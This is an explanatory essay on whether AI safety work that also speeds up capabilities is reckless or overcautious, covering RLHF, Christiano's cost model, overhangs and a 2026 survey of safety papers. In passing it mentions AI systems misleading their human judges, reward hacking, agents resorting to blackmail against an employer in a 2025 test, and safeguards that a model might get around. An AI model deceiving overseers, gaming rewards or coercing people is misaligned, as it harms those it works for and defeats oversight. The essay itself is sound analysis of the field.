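# Is an AI research area too reckless or too cautious? How far both sides can be reasonable, and how a newcomer should weigh them

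## What do people disagree about when they call a research area reckless or overcautious?

AI safety research tries to lower the chance that artificial intelligence systems cause serious harm, in the worst case human extinction. Some of it also makes AI systems more useful, which brings in money, customers and more AI development. Some people who worry about advanced AI call this kind of work reckless because it brings dangerous systems closer. Others who share that worry think it overcautious to stay away, because good safety research then goes undone while AI arrives at about the same time anyway. For *Anonymous advice*, a collection from before the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that also advance AI. Eleven answered. One wrote that the main effect of such work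 is to hasten "the destruction of everything", while another told students not to worry about it.

### The terms

Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things with fewer resources. An example is a way to train a large language model with half the computing power. Safety research is work intended to lower the chance that AI systems cause serious harm. For example, anomaly detection flags inputs or behaviour unlike anything the system has encountered before, so that a human can step in. Alignment research is the part of safety research aimed at making systems pursue what their developers intend.

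Most of the disagreement is about mixed work, which plausibly advances both safety and capabilities. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind that people rate highly. RLHF counts as alignment research because it brings the model's behaviour closer to what its developers want. It also makes a better product, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

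A capability side effect is an unintended speed-up in AI capabilities that safety research causes. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this a "capabilities externality" in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). In their example, a researcher can raise a model's score on a safety measure alone, or can make the model more intelligent in general, which raises the safety score too. Only the second approach has the side effect, and its overall effect on safety is unclear, because a more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage. Truthfulness, for instance, can improve in three ways: the model gets more facts right, expresses the right degree of confidence, or stops asserting what it does not hold to be true. Getting more facts right is capabilities progress, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on confidence and honesty instead.

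Some side effects of research come from commercial incentives. *HarmBench* (2024), a framework for automated red teaming (attacking a model to find its weak spots), acknowledges that such tools could make AI more reliable and so give companies a stronger reason to let it act on its own, but judges that protection against misuse outweighs this for now. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) answers the same questionnaire about side effects and reports a stricter precaution, the deliberate removal of every capabilities idea from the paper.

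Timelines are estimates of when AI will match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Someone who expects this in five years will see little point in a research programme that needs twenty to produce useful results, while someone who expects it in 2060 may think the same programme is the best one available.

An overhang is a stock of abilities that are within reach of existing models or hardware but not yet in use, and that could later arrive all at once. If AI companies held down their spending on training for five years while chips got cheaper and their cash reserves grew, they could then advance several steps within months. One of the 80,000 Hours respondents lists avoiding such a jump as a possible benefit of spending more now, because spending would then grow more slowly around the dangerous point and institutions would have longer to adapt.

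### Three disputes that often pass for one

Someone who calls a research area reckless may be making a claim about how dangerous advanced AI is, whether that area raises or lowers the danger, or what a particular researcher should do with their skills and job offers. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others.

The debate over RLHF shows that people can agree about the danger of AI and still disagree about a research area. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI, later defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and a critic disagreed in the comments. Both take catastrophic risk from AI seriously. The critic held that RLHF accounted for nearly all of the difference between ChatGPT and earlier models, and that ChatGPT's success led to something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought that training on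 examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect, and he guessed that skipping the ChatGPT release would have gained one to four weeks. The critic named the dialogue point as the likely crux, meaning a claim that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. That point concerns training methods and markets, so neither of them could have settled it by estimating how likely AI is to kill everyone.

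People who agree about the research can also disagree about what an individual should do. One 80,000 Hours respondent wishes AI companies would slow down, yet tells people early in their careers to work at one if it suits them, because a junior employee learns a lot there and adds very little to capabilities. Another thinks that nobody should publish capabilities advances, and that people who cannot find a job that avoids this should not work. The essay *We're not ready* makes a different distinction: it favors a worldwide pause in AI development now, but is less sure that a pause by only some developers would be good.

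The disputes cannot be fully separated. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their systems, and he objects to treating the chance of disaster as fixed. If he is right, how dangerous AI is depends on who is building it and with what safeguards, and partly on which safety research exists by then.

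### A field where both sides go to the same parties

The quarrel is unusually personal because the people who fear advanced AI and the people who build it are often friends, colleagues or the same people. In 2022, Scott Alexander compared this on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to an imaginary "fossil fuel community". Exxon and Shell do "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace does "fossil fuel safety", everyone attends the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron.

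The joke is based on real history. Shane Legg, an early proponent of AI safety, co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. OpenAI's founders presented it as a safeguard against dangerous AI. Safety researchers then left OpenAI and started Anthropic. Alexander notes that most of Anthropic's $580 million funding round came from rationalists and effective altruists, overlapping communities where worry about AI is common. When he wrote, two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, which he called the two biggest capabilities companies.

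Alexander asked why safety advocates did not fight the companies, as environmentalists would, and favored staying on friendly terms. He argued that shaming companies would hurt the ones most responsive to shame and give the lead to others that care less. Safety researchers would also lose funding, goodwill and access to the latest models. He asked whether it would be better for OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or for Facebook to reach it in 2044. He admitted that he had made up the dates, and that if the choice were between 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might change everything. His case for friendly relations therefore depends on the delay being short.

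The comparison also leaves out that an alignment researcher can make AI more capable without wanting to, whereas Greenpeace's campaigns don't uncover new oil.

### The range of positions

The strictest position is withdrawal from anything that speeds AI up. In *Request* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, asked everyone who pushes the frontier of AI capabilities for its own sake to stop. He called such work "highly anti-social". He wants people to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with roughly human abilities across the board) one day, but expects everyone to die if they do it before they understand what they are doing. He exempted alignment researchers who regret that their work also advances capabilities. Someone replied that this excuses nearly everyone, because no reader will think they are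 the villain. Soares conceded that some people will rationalise in this way, but thought the request was still worth making. Other advocates of withdrawal also worry about products built on existing models, since promising products attract funding.

Many safety researchers would rather do the work and ignore small side effects on capabilities. One 80,000 Hours respondent rejects the common advice to stick to the "purer" areas of safety, because a complete solution will also need the mixed areas, where safety work may advance capabilities. Another respondent in the same collection suggests discussing a mixed project with others first, but expects that going ahead will usually be right, because one project that isn't trying to advance capabilities adds little compared with the many that are. Hendrycks and Mazeika also advise doing safety research, but they want researchers to measure its effect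 on capabilities and preferably choose topics with almost none. They leave capabilities to the rest of the field, where many people already work on them.

People also disagree about working on capabilities at a company they consider careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explains the reasoning behind Anthropic. If careful people refuse to build AI, the world loses its benefits or authoritarian powers get it, "while building it too fast is reckless". Anthropic's "middle way" was to succeed commercially while making safety something that companies compete on. An 80,000 Hours respondent tolerates such jobs for a different reason, that a good deal depends on whether the leading companies can deal with one another in good faith, and employees can help with that. Critics see these arguments as an excuse, and another respondent calls people who speed up progress on behalf of "friendly"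 companies extremely irresponsible. When Amodei warned against "doomerism" in January 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was caricaturing people more worried than himself while affirming his own commitment to the race.

Some people doubt that AI is dangerous. Alexander cites Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, as saying that AI will be fine and that warnings of existential risk are "irresponsible". On that view, it is a bonus if research advances AI capabilities as a side effect, and delay harms people. One commenter on Soares's *Request* borrowed his word and called it highly antisocial *not* to advance AI, because a powerful technology could relieve human misery. Someone could make that argument and still accept that AI poses a modest risk, if they think waiting would do more harm.

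### From MIRI's secrecy to the calls of 2026

Worry about side effects shaped research policy well before ChatGPT. MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) announced that most of the institute's research would become "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay internal unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit.

MIRI reasoned from two analogies. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so the user knows how large the error can be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and if all alignment insights were like that, MIRI should publish as widely as possible. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though an engineer can run an image classifier without thinking much about it. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of insight it would find. It had also noticed that its researchers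 thought more freely in private, where they did not have to check every idea for possible misuse before exploring it. MIRI acknowledged that secrecy would make recruitment and fundraising harder, reduce outside feedback and add overhead, and it expected to face most of these drawbacks in full.

It is still hard to say whether MIRI's secrecy policy was wise. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* (2023), an essay against excessive caution, quotes an insider who later thought that "we were overly cautious" and lacked the evidence to justify so much secrecy. A reply to the essay pointed out that outsiders cannot judge because they do not know what MIRI withheld.

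By 2022 the argument had widened from secrecy to include speed. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) complained that people who feared extinction had largely dismissed actively slowing AI, although "don't speed it up" was a popular view. She saw an odd double standard in their enthusiasm for working on alignment despite its enormous difficulty, when they dismissed coordination as too difficult. She didn't consider restraint radical, since societies have held back human cloning, nuclear energy and much medical research. She did not claim to know that slowing down was right, but thought the first guess should be "probably".

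In October 2023, *I Would Have Solved Alignment* distinguished three ways to slow AI development: governments can slow everyone down, companies can agree to slow down together, or worried individuals can drop out one by one. The essay objected only to individuals dropping out, because companies then carry on with fewer worried employees, alignment research gets worse, and the field loses experts who could lend weight to a call for regulation. The reply to it accepted many of these drawbacks but argued for weighing them case by case, and defended holding back an idea that others will discover anyway.

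Most of the public calls in 2026 are for AI developers to slow down together. In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In September Amodei called for slower capabilities progress, though not a halt, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently on their own, but recent incidents had changed his mind. He hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He proposed starting with outside evaluators inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democracies and then between governments.

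Some people distrust those calling for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic is currently winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports reactions ranging from "marketing ploy" to a demand to stop the technology entirely, as well as President Trump's refusal of a slowdown.

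Amodei's three steps are for companies and governments. Someone can support all three and still think an individual researcher wastes a good idea by shelving an RLHF project for fear of speeding up AI by an hour.

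## When would mixed research do more harm than good?

A project that speeds up AI progress by an hour is well worth doing if it saves safety researchers a month, but it only does harm if it teaches them nothing. Paul Christiano quantified this tradeoff in a comment on Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). Conjecture, a company that works on alignment, had criticised his defence of RLHF. Christiano replied that a useful version of the criticism would have to be quantitative, and offered a simple model.

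### Christiano's estimate

The model has three inputs:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. Christiano uses 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety work.
- B is how much those researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects, compared with how much they would by working on capabilities directly. He guesses 0.1.
- C is how many times worse a month of faster capabilities is than a month of faster safety research is good. He uses 10.

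The formula compares the harm and benefit of one month of safety research. If all AI researchers worked on capabilities for a month, they would produce one month of capabilities progress. Safety researchers are a share A of them, so they would account for A months. Their safety work advances capabilities only B times as much, or A × B months. It also produces a full month of safety progress, since they are the whole safety field. Each month of capabilities progress does C times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, so harm divided by benefit is A × B × C.

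With A at 1%, safety research brings capabilities forward by about 43 minutes each month. Multiplying by C, which is 10, makes the damage equal to losing seven hours of safety research a month, or 1% of the benefit. With A at 10%, capabilities come forward by about seven hours each month, and the damage equals losing three days of safety research, or 10% of the benefit. The table shows the results for larger values of B, with C still at 10.

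| B | Harm as a share of benefit, A = 1% | Harm as a share of benefit, A = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

If C is 10, a project that advances capabilities by a day has to advance safety by ten days to break even. This doesn't rule out most mixed projects, because the safety field is so small that a given amount of work advances it a lot.

Christiano thinks the most interesting disagreement is about B. He has the impression that many people in the safety community put it near 1, and near 10 for "good alignment work". If B were 10, an alignment researcher would speed up capabilities ten times as much as the same person would by trying to. With A at 10%, safety researchers would also cause as much capabilities progress as the whole AI field would by working on nothing else. It is hard to believe that research papers alone could do that. Christiano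 says side effects would be worth thinking about if he believed B was 1, and a major consideration in choosing projects if he believed it was 10.

C is no better measured. If capabilities arrive a month sooner, people have a month less for everything they do to prepare for advanced AI, so C depends on how many other kinds of preparation matter as much as safety research. Christiano asks whether there are 2, 10 or 100. He thought the number had been much lower than 10 in the past and would rise as the world adapted to AI.

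He then makes two corrections, both of which give less reason to worry. In the model, safety research is a tenth of all useful preparation, but capabilities research is the only thing that brings advanced AI closer. More computing power, experience with products and a growing workforce also bring it closer, and he puts the contribution of research below 30%. The corrections lower his own estimate of the harm to about 1% of the benefit.

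The other correction is that a safety field loses more than 30% of its output if it avoids 30% of its possible topics, because researchers crowd into the remaining topics and get in each other's way. Christiano guesses that this is at least two to four times worse than cutting work on every topic by 30%. Four times 30% would be 120% of the field's output, so the range can only be a rough indication, but avoiding topics does seem worse than an even cut.

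Some opponents of mixed research don't really dispute these numbers. They think the supposed safety progress doesn't make anyone safer. Christiano says such people should argue that the work doesn't help, since it would then be a bad use of time even if it had no side effects. He made a related point two years earlier, answering readers' questions in *AMA Paul Christiano, alignment researcher* (2021). He said that for people making a serious effort to do good, work that doesn't matter is typically a bigger worry than work that does net harm.

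### The test case: human feedback

The formula gives an average for the whole field, but a single project can be far from average. RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is the project people argue about most. The main alternative is supervised learning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers that people supply.

Christiano worked on RLHF because he thinks the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people, perhaps with AI assistance, judge what a system does and train it on their judgements. He expected this to fail in interesting ways, such as a system learning to mislead its judges. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought it was too expensive to work, so they weren't interested in how it might fail later. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* he argues that researchers had to build the basic version before they could study its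 failures or try more ambitious schemes, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, though not the top 10, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. At C = 10, the work would have had to save the safety field about a month to be worthwhile.

The critic who blamed RLHF for ChatGPT's success estimated a much larger effect than Christiano did, but they came closer to agreeing once they compared definitions. The critic was measuring a $10 billion increase against total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year, and Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2–5%. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release brought AGI one to four weeks closer. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because this money would go more directly into building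 AGI than most AI investment does, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Taking half, RLHF brought AGI four to eight weeks closer, and at C = 10 it would have had to bring safety research forward by 40 to 80 weeks to make up for that.

It's not clear that RLHF did that. Christiano concedes that most of the follow-up research, which was the main reason for the work, didn't work well on models of GPT-3's generation. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others for a few years and worked on something else. He finds this the most compelling argument against the work's impact, although it makes the work premature, which is a milder fault than recklessness.

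New evidence about the harm arrived within weeks, when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that behaved erratically. The critic believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and took its behavior as proof that supervised learning could not have produced a viable ChatGPT. Others replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since older models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as Sydney did. The claim about Microsoft's methods was an outsider's guess, so Sydney is weak evidence either way.

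### Do early speed-ups grow?

Conjecture objected to the kind of reasoning behind the defence of RLHF. It argued that markets don't reliably find every good idea, so someone who says "others would have done it soon" may be wrong. Even if they are right, small advances compound, so making one early can bring dangerous AI much closer. The effects also add up if every alignment researcher excuses their own small advance.

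The point that small contributions add up is a good reply to an individual who calls their own contribution negligible, but it doesn't affect A × B × C, because that product already includes every safety researcher.

In the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who has worked at DeepMind, challenged the point about compounding. Suppose capabilities double every year. A discovery that raises them by 10% overnight moves the whole curve forward by about 50 days, the time the field would have needed to grow 10% anyway. Every later milestone then arrives about 50 days sooner, however far away it is. The gap in capabilities keeps growing, but safety researchers are short of time, and the time they lose stays at about 50 days. Shah also pointed out that the "small" push in Conjecture's graph amounted to a third to a half of all the time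 remaining before catastrophe.

Conjecture answered that the graph was only an illustration, and that $2 billion of extra investment growing at 20% a year becomes far more than $2 billion after ten years. The arithmetic is right, since the total would be about $12 billion, but Shah objected that dollars were the wrong measure.

Conjecture's conclusion can still be right if growth is faster than exponential. One commenter suggested hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the growth rate is proportional to the current level, a 10% jump shortens the remaining time by about 9%. That is eleven months if the end point is ten years away but only two months if it is two years away, so early pushes lose more time. Growth might follow this pattern if AI systems do much of the research on their successors. For past technologies, a commenter from the research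 group AI Impacts reported preliminary, unpublished work in which a large advance seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress, which fits Shah's picture better.

The two sides also disagree about a real case, chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers by getting it to write out its reasoning step by step. Conjecture says people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that runs on a language model, knew the trick for a few years before it spread, and that this delay slowed progress drastically. Christiano thinks the trick caught on when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that the delay had almost no effect on timelines.

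Conjecture's last argument is that incentives favor capabilities work. Investors, journals and the press reward it, and one group can go ahead without anyone else's agreement, so people will find excuses for it faster than they find objections. Conjecture therefore wants the case for deliberately advancing capabilities to be overwhelming before anyone acts on it. Shah replied that the alignment researchers he knew felt other pressures more strongly, including discomfort at contributing to a disaster and disapproval from friends. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* argues more generally that such calculations can support either conclusion, and that people will want theirs to favor the work they already do. That is a good reason to distrust a researcher's estimate of their own B, but it doesn't provide a more accurate estimate.

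Conjecture and Christiano agreed on a good deal. Conjecture said its main target was people who advance capabilities on purpose and call it helpful to alignment, and Christiano agreed that such deliberate capabilities work mattered far more than the side effects of safety research.

### The overhang argument

In his model, Christiano counts a month of faster capabilities as a month lost. He thinks the real loss is smaller, because avoiding RLHF creates an overhang in which people underestimate what models can do and then catch up quickly when they find out.

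Christiano illustrates this with an example. Suppose researchers make AI look a year more advanced today than it otherwise would. Advanced AI might then arrive only half a year sooner, because new chips, trained staff and larger budgets still take time. The world loses a year now and gets half a year back later. If a later year is worth twice as much as a year now, the two cancel out. He thinks later years are worth more, since safety researchers will have more dangerous systems to study and governments will be paying attention.

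A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* argues similarly that the most important factor is the length of the critical period between understanding roughly how to build AGI and having a strong superintelligence. The commenter guesses that each doubling of that period could be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the whole future, and that keeping the systems in use close to the limit of what is possible might help lengthen it.

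Conjecture replies that closing an overhang always means discovering capabilities sooner, and that nobody knows which capabilities are safe with which model. Another commenter on its essay described a world in which closing an overhang is the only step left before AGI, so closing it early would obviously be bad. Closing one is clearly good only if others were certain to close it anyway and the demonstration attracts no new money or talent, but ChatGPT attracted a lot of both.

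Christiano guesses that faster progress switched from helpful to harmful around GPT-3, while Conjecture would put the change around GPT-2. He also thought it fairly likely that he would later come to see faster progress in 2023 as beneficial, if safety work that year turned out to matter little compared with work nearer the end.

### Research that needs years in sequence

In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares argues against the idea that progress in safety can make up for progress in capabilities at all. According to *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024), the term comes from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It means holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that make people safer. Soares thinks most projects that advance alignment by two units for every unit of capabilities do more harm than good, though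 a researcher might think they meet this standard.

In his simplified model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of them, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A project that completes all 900 shareable years but brings AGI two years closer would be fatal, because the 25-year pieces could no longer be finished in time.

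Soares expects some parts of alignment research to take a long time because the field still lacks the right concepts. He doubts that a large team could have rushed general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. Sometimes a field has to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with the half-finished ideas of the last one. By contrast, he thinks capabilities researchers can make progress by adding people.

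Christiano disagrees, and says that Soares doesn't really present any evidence or argument. That is a little harsh, since the historical examples are an argument, but they only show that some sciences have worked this way, and nobody has shown that alignment will. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives a reason to doubt the other half of the claim. It proposes that research in general can absorb only as much effort as people can divide up and recombine, which would mean that a company can't speed up capabilities indefinitely by adding researchers either.

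The simplified model is also very sensitive to timelines. If AGI is 60 years away, losing two years does no harm, and if it is ten years away, the 25-year pieces won't be finished anyway. Losing two years changes the outcome only if AGI arrives somewhere in between. Soares says his real model is more complicated, and if nobody knows how long the pieces take, any lost month might be the one needed. But someone who expects AGI within ten years and believes in 25-year pieces should put their hopes in a very long pause, because abstaining from RLHF papers won't delay AGI by 15 years.

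### What staying away costs

*I Would Have Solved Alignment* makes the fullest case for the opposite view, that caution itself does damage. It distinguishes three things that worried people avoid: capabilities jobs, alignment research that might have side effects, and anything else connected with AI, such as investing in startups or building apps.

Leaving capabilities jobs also reduces safety research, because companies that worry about AI hire alignment researchers, and there were already more qualified applicants than jobs. Researchers outside these companies have less computing power, less practical knowledge and poorer access to new models, though how much they need such models is disputed. Engineers at the companies will also be less interested in reading their work.

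Avoiding alignment research that might also advance capabilities does more direct damage. The essay argues that knowing how to build an aligned general intelligence includes knowing how to build a general intelligence. Promising alignment ideas will therefore usually have some use for capabilities, and a researcher who avoids every such idea may be left with ideas that lead nowhere.

The essay also raises a concern about who will speak up for regulation, since researchers become eminent by publishing AI research. If everyone who worries about AI avoids publishing it, the next generation of professors will consist of people who don't worry. A commenter objected that Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known academics who warn about AI, are credible partly because they don't work for a leading company. Someone replied that both had still built their reputations on capabilities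 research. The commenter and the person who replied then agreed that the effect would be slow, which makes it less important to anyone who expects advanced AI soon.

The essay's weak point is that it never estimates how much withdrawal would slow AI down, yet it concludes that the time gained isn't worth it. Christiano's inputs give a partial estimate. If all safety researchers stopped work tomorrow, capabilities would lose A × B of their progress, or 0.1–1%. Over ten years, that is a delay of between four days and five weeks, and ten years of safety research would be lost. With B at 1, the delay is between five weeks and a year. These figures leave out worried people who work directly on capabilities, whose departure would slow things down more.

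Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, wrote the reply that argued for judging case by case. He says people who join OpenAI to promote safety should keep checking what they are working on, whether they are actually speaking up for the things they meant to, and whether colleagues are influencing their views in ways they wouldn't endorse. He says investors should ask who would have provided the money if they hadn't, and whether they have any influence over the company.

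The essay's author answered that most people would do more good if they stopped thinking about timelines and asked only how to reduce the risk. Byrnes called that a really bad plan, because some projects speed up AI by a tiny amount for a large gain in safety, others speed it up a lot for a small gain, and people who ignore timelines can't tell which is which. He admits that judging each case is stressful and that he never knows whether he got it right. Byrnes has the better argument here, since even Christiano's low estimate is an average, so some projects could still be very bad.

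### Counting the companies

The largest challenge to a low B comes from people who count companies as well as papers. People who worried about AI helped found and staff DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which together account for a large part of recent capabilities progress. If that counts as a side effect of the safety movement, nobody needs to estimate A and B separately. If the movement caused 30% of the past decade's capabilities progress and C = 10, the harm would be three times the benefit.

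Defenders of the movement reply that anyone who counts costs this broadly has to count benefits as broadly. The movement also made AI risk a subject that governments discuss, and without it people might have met the same dangers a few years later and less prepared. Defenders also say that the effects of past recruits are a poor guide to the effect of the next one. When few people took AGI seriously, someone who did might start a company. Now that the idea is widespread, another safety researcher is unlikely to have that effect. Critics answer that people who think independently about advanced AI still speed it up, because they work out what to build next.

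Both sides could be right, because a few founders can dominate an average. Imagine 1,000 safety researchers, of whom 999 have a B of 0.1 and one starts a company and has a B of 1,000. The average is 1.1, eleven times what it would be without the founder, but it is a poor guide to the other 999. Christiano held a similar view. He thought the best argument that his OpenAI work had done harm was that safety-minded people had been involved in training language models. He considered RLHF itself a smaller factor. In 2023 he considered OpenAI probably bad for safety overall. He expected Anthropic to do more good than harm because it accelerated AI much less than OpenAI did and made a more credible claim to be safer than its rivals, though he felt uneasy about its plan and would not have joined in himself.

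The first of those reasons no longer holds, because Anthropic is now at the front of the race. People inside the company also dispute the second. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has pitched itself as the more responsible developer since its founding, but that two current employees publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had warned on leaving that what the company was building was dangerous.

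Other inputs have changed since 2023 too. B has probably fallen for a project like RLHF, since companies now have strong commercial reasons to do that work themselves. Epoch AI gives agent teams, in which many AI systems share a task, as an example of a technology that lets a project use more effort at once. Agent teams should help with both capabilities research and the 900 person-years of work that people can share in Soares's model. They shorten the 25-year pieces only if AI can also do the slow conceptual thinking faster.

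C has probably risen, as Christiano predicted. In 2023 few institutions were using the time they had. By September 2026 the heads of leading companies were discussing outside evaluators and a slower pace, and Senator Bernie Sanders was promising a bill to pause AI development. If a month is now worth 100 months of safety research in Christiano's sense, his original A and B give a harm of 10–100% of the benefit, or 3–30% after his correction for the other causes of AI progress. Mixed research still does more good than harm on average, but the margin is much smaller, so a bad project could more easily do net harm.

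The overhang discount has also shrunk. It assumed that later years are worth about twice as much as the present one, which becomes less true as advanced AI gets closer. If the years are worth the same, bringing AI forward by a year and getting half of that year back later is a net loss of six months.

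## Does safety research need more capable models?

In his A × B × C estimate, Christiano counts faster capabilities progress as harmful to safety. The companies that build frontier models say it also helps, because safety researchers need capable models to work on. If they are right, someone who helps to build such models is also helping safety research. Part of this claim can be checked against published safety research.

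### What the companies and their critics claim

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) calls safety research on frontier systems "necessary" and a major reason the company exists. It gives four reasons. Many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Many safety methods, such as debate, work only on large models. People are worried about future models, so researchers need to see how well methods work as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

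Anthropic admitted the risk of speeding up the development of dangerous systems, but argued that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier. The company said it had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and released it only when the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* had the impression that Claude was still ahead of the best public models when it came out, and feared that the two supposedly safety-minded companies were just racing each other.

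Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a broader claim the same year in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He called discussing safety and capabilities separately a "false dichotomy" and wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. He added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress has to increase. Faster capability progress won't achieve that if each improvement in models brings a fixed amount of safety progress, because both will speed up together and the ratio will stay the same.

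Both companies have kept to this position. *The Checklist*, written at Anthropic, says its safety work depends "in large part on our access to frontier technology". OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says researchers have to learn from systems in real use as well as from theory. Both companies also sell these models, which is a reason to check the claim but doesn't make it false.

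Critics answer that theory and older models are enough for most useful safety work, and that new capabilities mainly bring new dangers. They often point out that capabilities are far ahead of alignment, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, did in *Time* in 2023. But a large gap doesn't show that older models would have been enough to close it.

### What 521 contributions show

In 2026 a researcher tested both views on 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, drawn from three yearly reviews of the field. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read each contribution together with its date, the models it used and information about the best model of the time. It then scored how much the central result depended on frontier models:

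- 1 means that the result didn't depend on access to AI models at all. An example is a 2022 paper that defines reward hacking (scoring well on a goal's stand-in without achieving the goal) and proves theorems about it.
- 2 means that models below the frontier were enough. A 2024 paper on defending models against unforeseen failures used Llama-2-7B-chat and two older systems.
- 3 means that stronger models improved the work, but weaker ones also showed the main result. In a 2025 test of whether AI agents would turn on their employer, the frontier models of the day took part, but the weaker DeepSeek-R1 also resorted to blackmail in 79% of the main trials.
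- 4 means that the result needed a frontier model. In a 2024 paper, OpenAI trained its new reasoning model o1 to think through written safety rules before answering.

Using a frontier model earned a contribution a 4 only if there was also evidence that a weaker model would not have been enough. The classifier could not score 44 contributions for lack of information, which left 477 with scores.

| What the central result needed | All 477 scored | 96 most cited |
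|---|---|---|
| No model, or one below the frontier (1–2) | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Helped by stronger models (3) | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| A frontier model (4) | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Only 13 contributions needed a frontier model. Even among papers with an author at a frontier company, where access is best, the share was 6.1%. Both figures should be far higher if safety research generally depended on frontier models. But stronger models helped with a third of all contributions and almost half of the most cited, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that capabilities contribute little to safety either.

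The companies contributed to 36.3% of the papers with known affiliations but 52.0% of the highly cited ones. This fits the view that access matters, although the companies' fame may also attract citations. Highly cited papers more often tested both open and closed models (72.0%, against 64.2% of all papers that used models), so being able to repeat an experiment on many models may matter more than having the best one.

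Fields within AI safety differ so much in their need for capable models that claims about "safety research" as a whole aren't very useful. In evaluations, which measure what models can do and how they behave, stronger models helped with 62.5% of the work. In interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, 86.5% of 104 papers didn't need stronger models, and neither did any of the 43 theory papers. Research on monitoring and controlling AI systems that might work against their developers needed frontier models most often, in 8.9% of the work. It's hard to test a safeguard on a model too weak to get around it. Pausing frontier development would therefore slow some evaluations and control research but hardly affect theory.

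### How far to trust the scores

The author labelled ten contributions by hand and agreed with the classifier on five. On the other five, their scores differed by one level, and the classifier's was higher in four, so the classifier probably overstates how often stronger models helped. None of the disagreements involved the frontier category, but ten contributions are too few to show how accurate the classifier is for that category.

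In a second, more reassuring check, the author had the model score the same 100 contributions under neutral instructions and under two versions that each leaned towards one side. The model put 5% in the frontier category under the instructions that favored the companies' view, and none under the other two. The split between "helped by stronger models" and "didn't need them" moved by about ten percentage points. So it is fairly safe to say that frontier dependence was rare in this collection, but the 32.9% figure is only approximate.

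The collection leaves out unpublished work inside the companies, where one would most expect researchers to depend on frontier models. More than half of the scored items are from 2025. Citations are a weak measure of importance because they depend on the field and where a paper appeared. The data are descriptive, so they can't show how much safety research would have happened if models had improved more slowly.

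### Why this doesn't settle whether faster is better

The scale compares each paper with the frontier of its own time. A model below the frontier in 2025 could do far more than the best model of 2020. The blackmail experiment didn't need the newest model, but nobody could have run it on GPT-2. The share of contributions made without stronger models fell from 88.0% in 2019–2022 to 61.3% in 2023, perhaps because researchers now had capable chat models to study.

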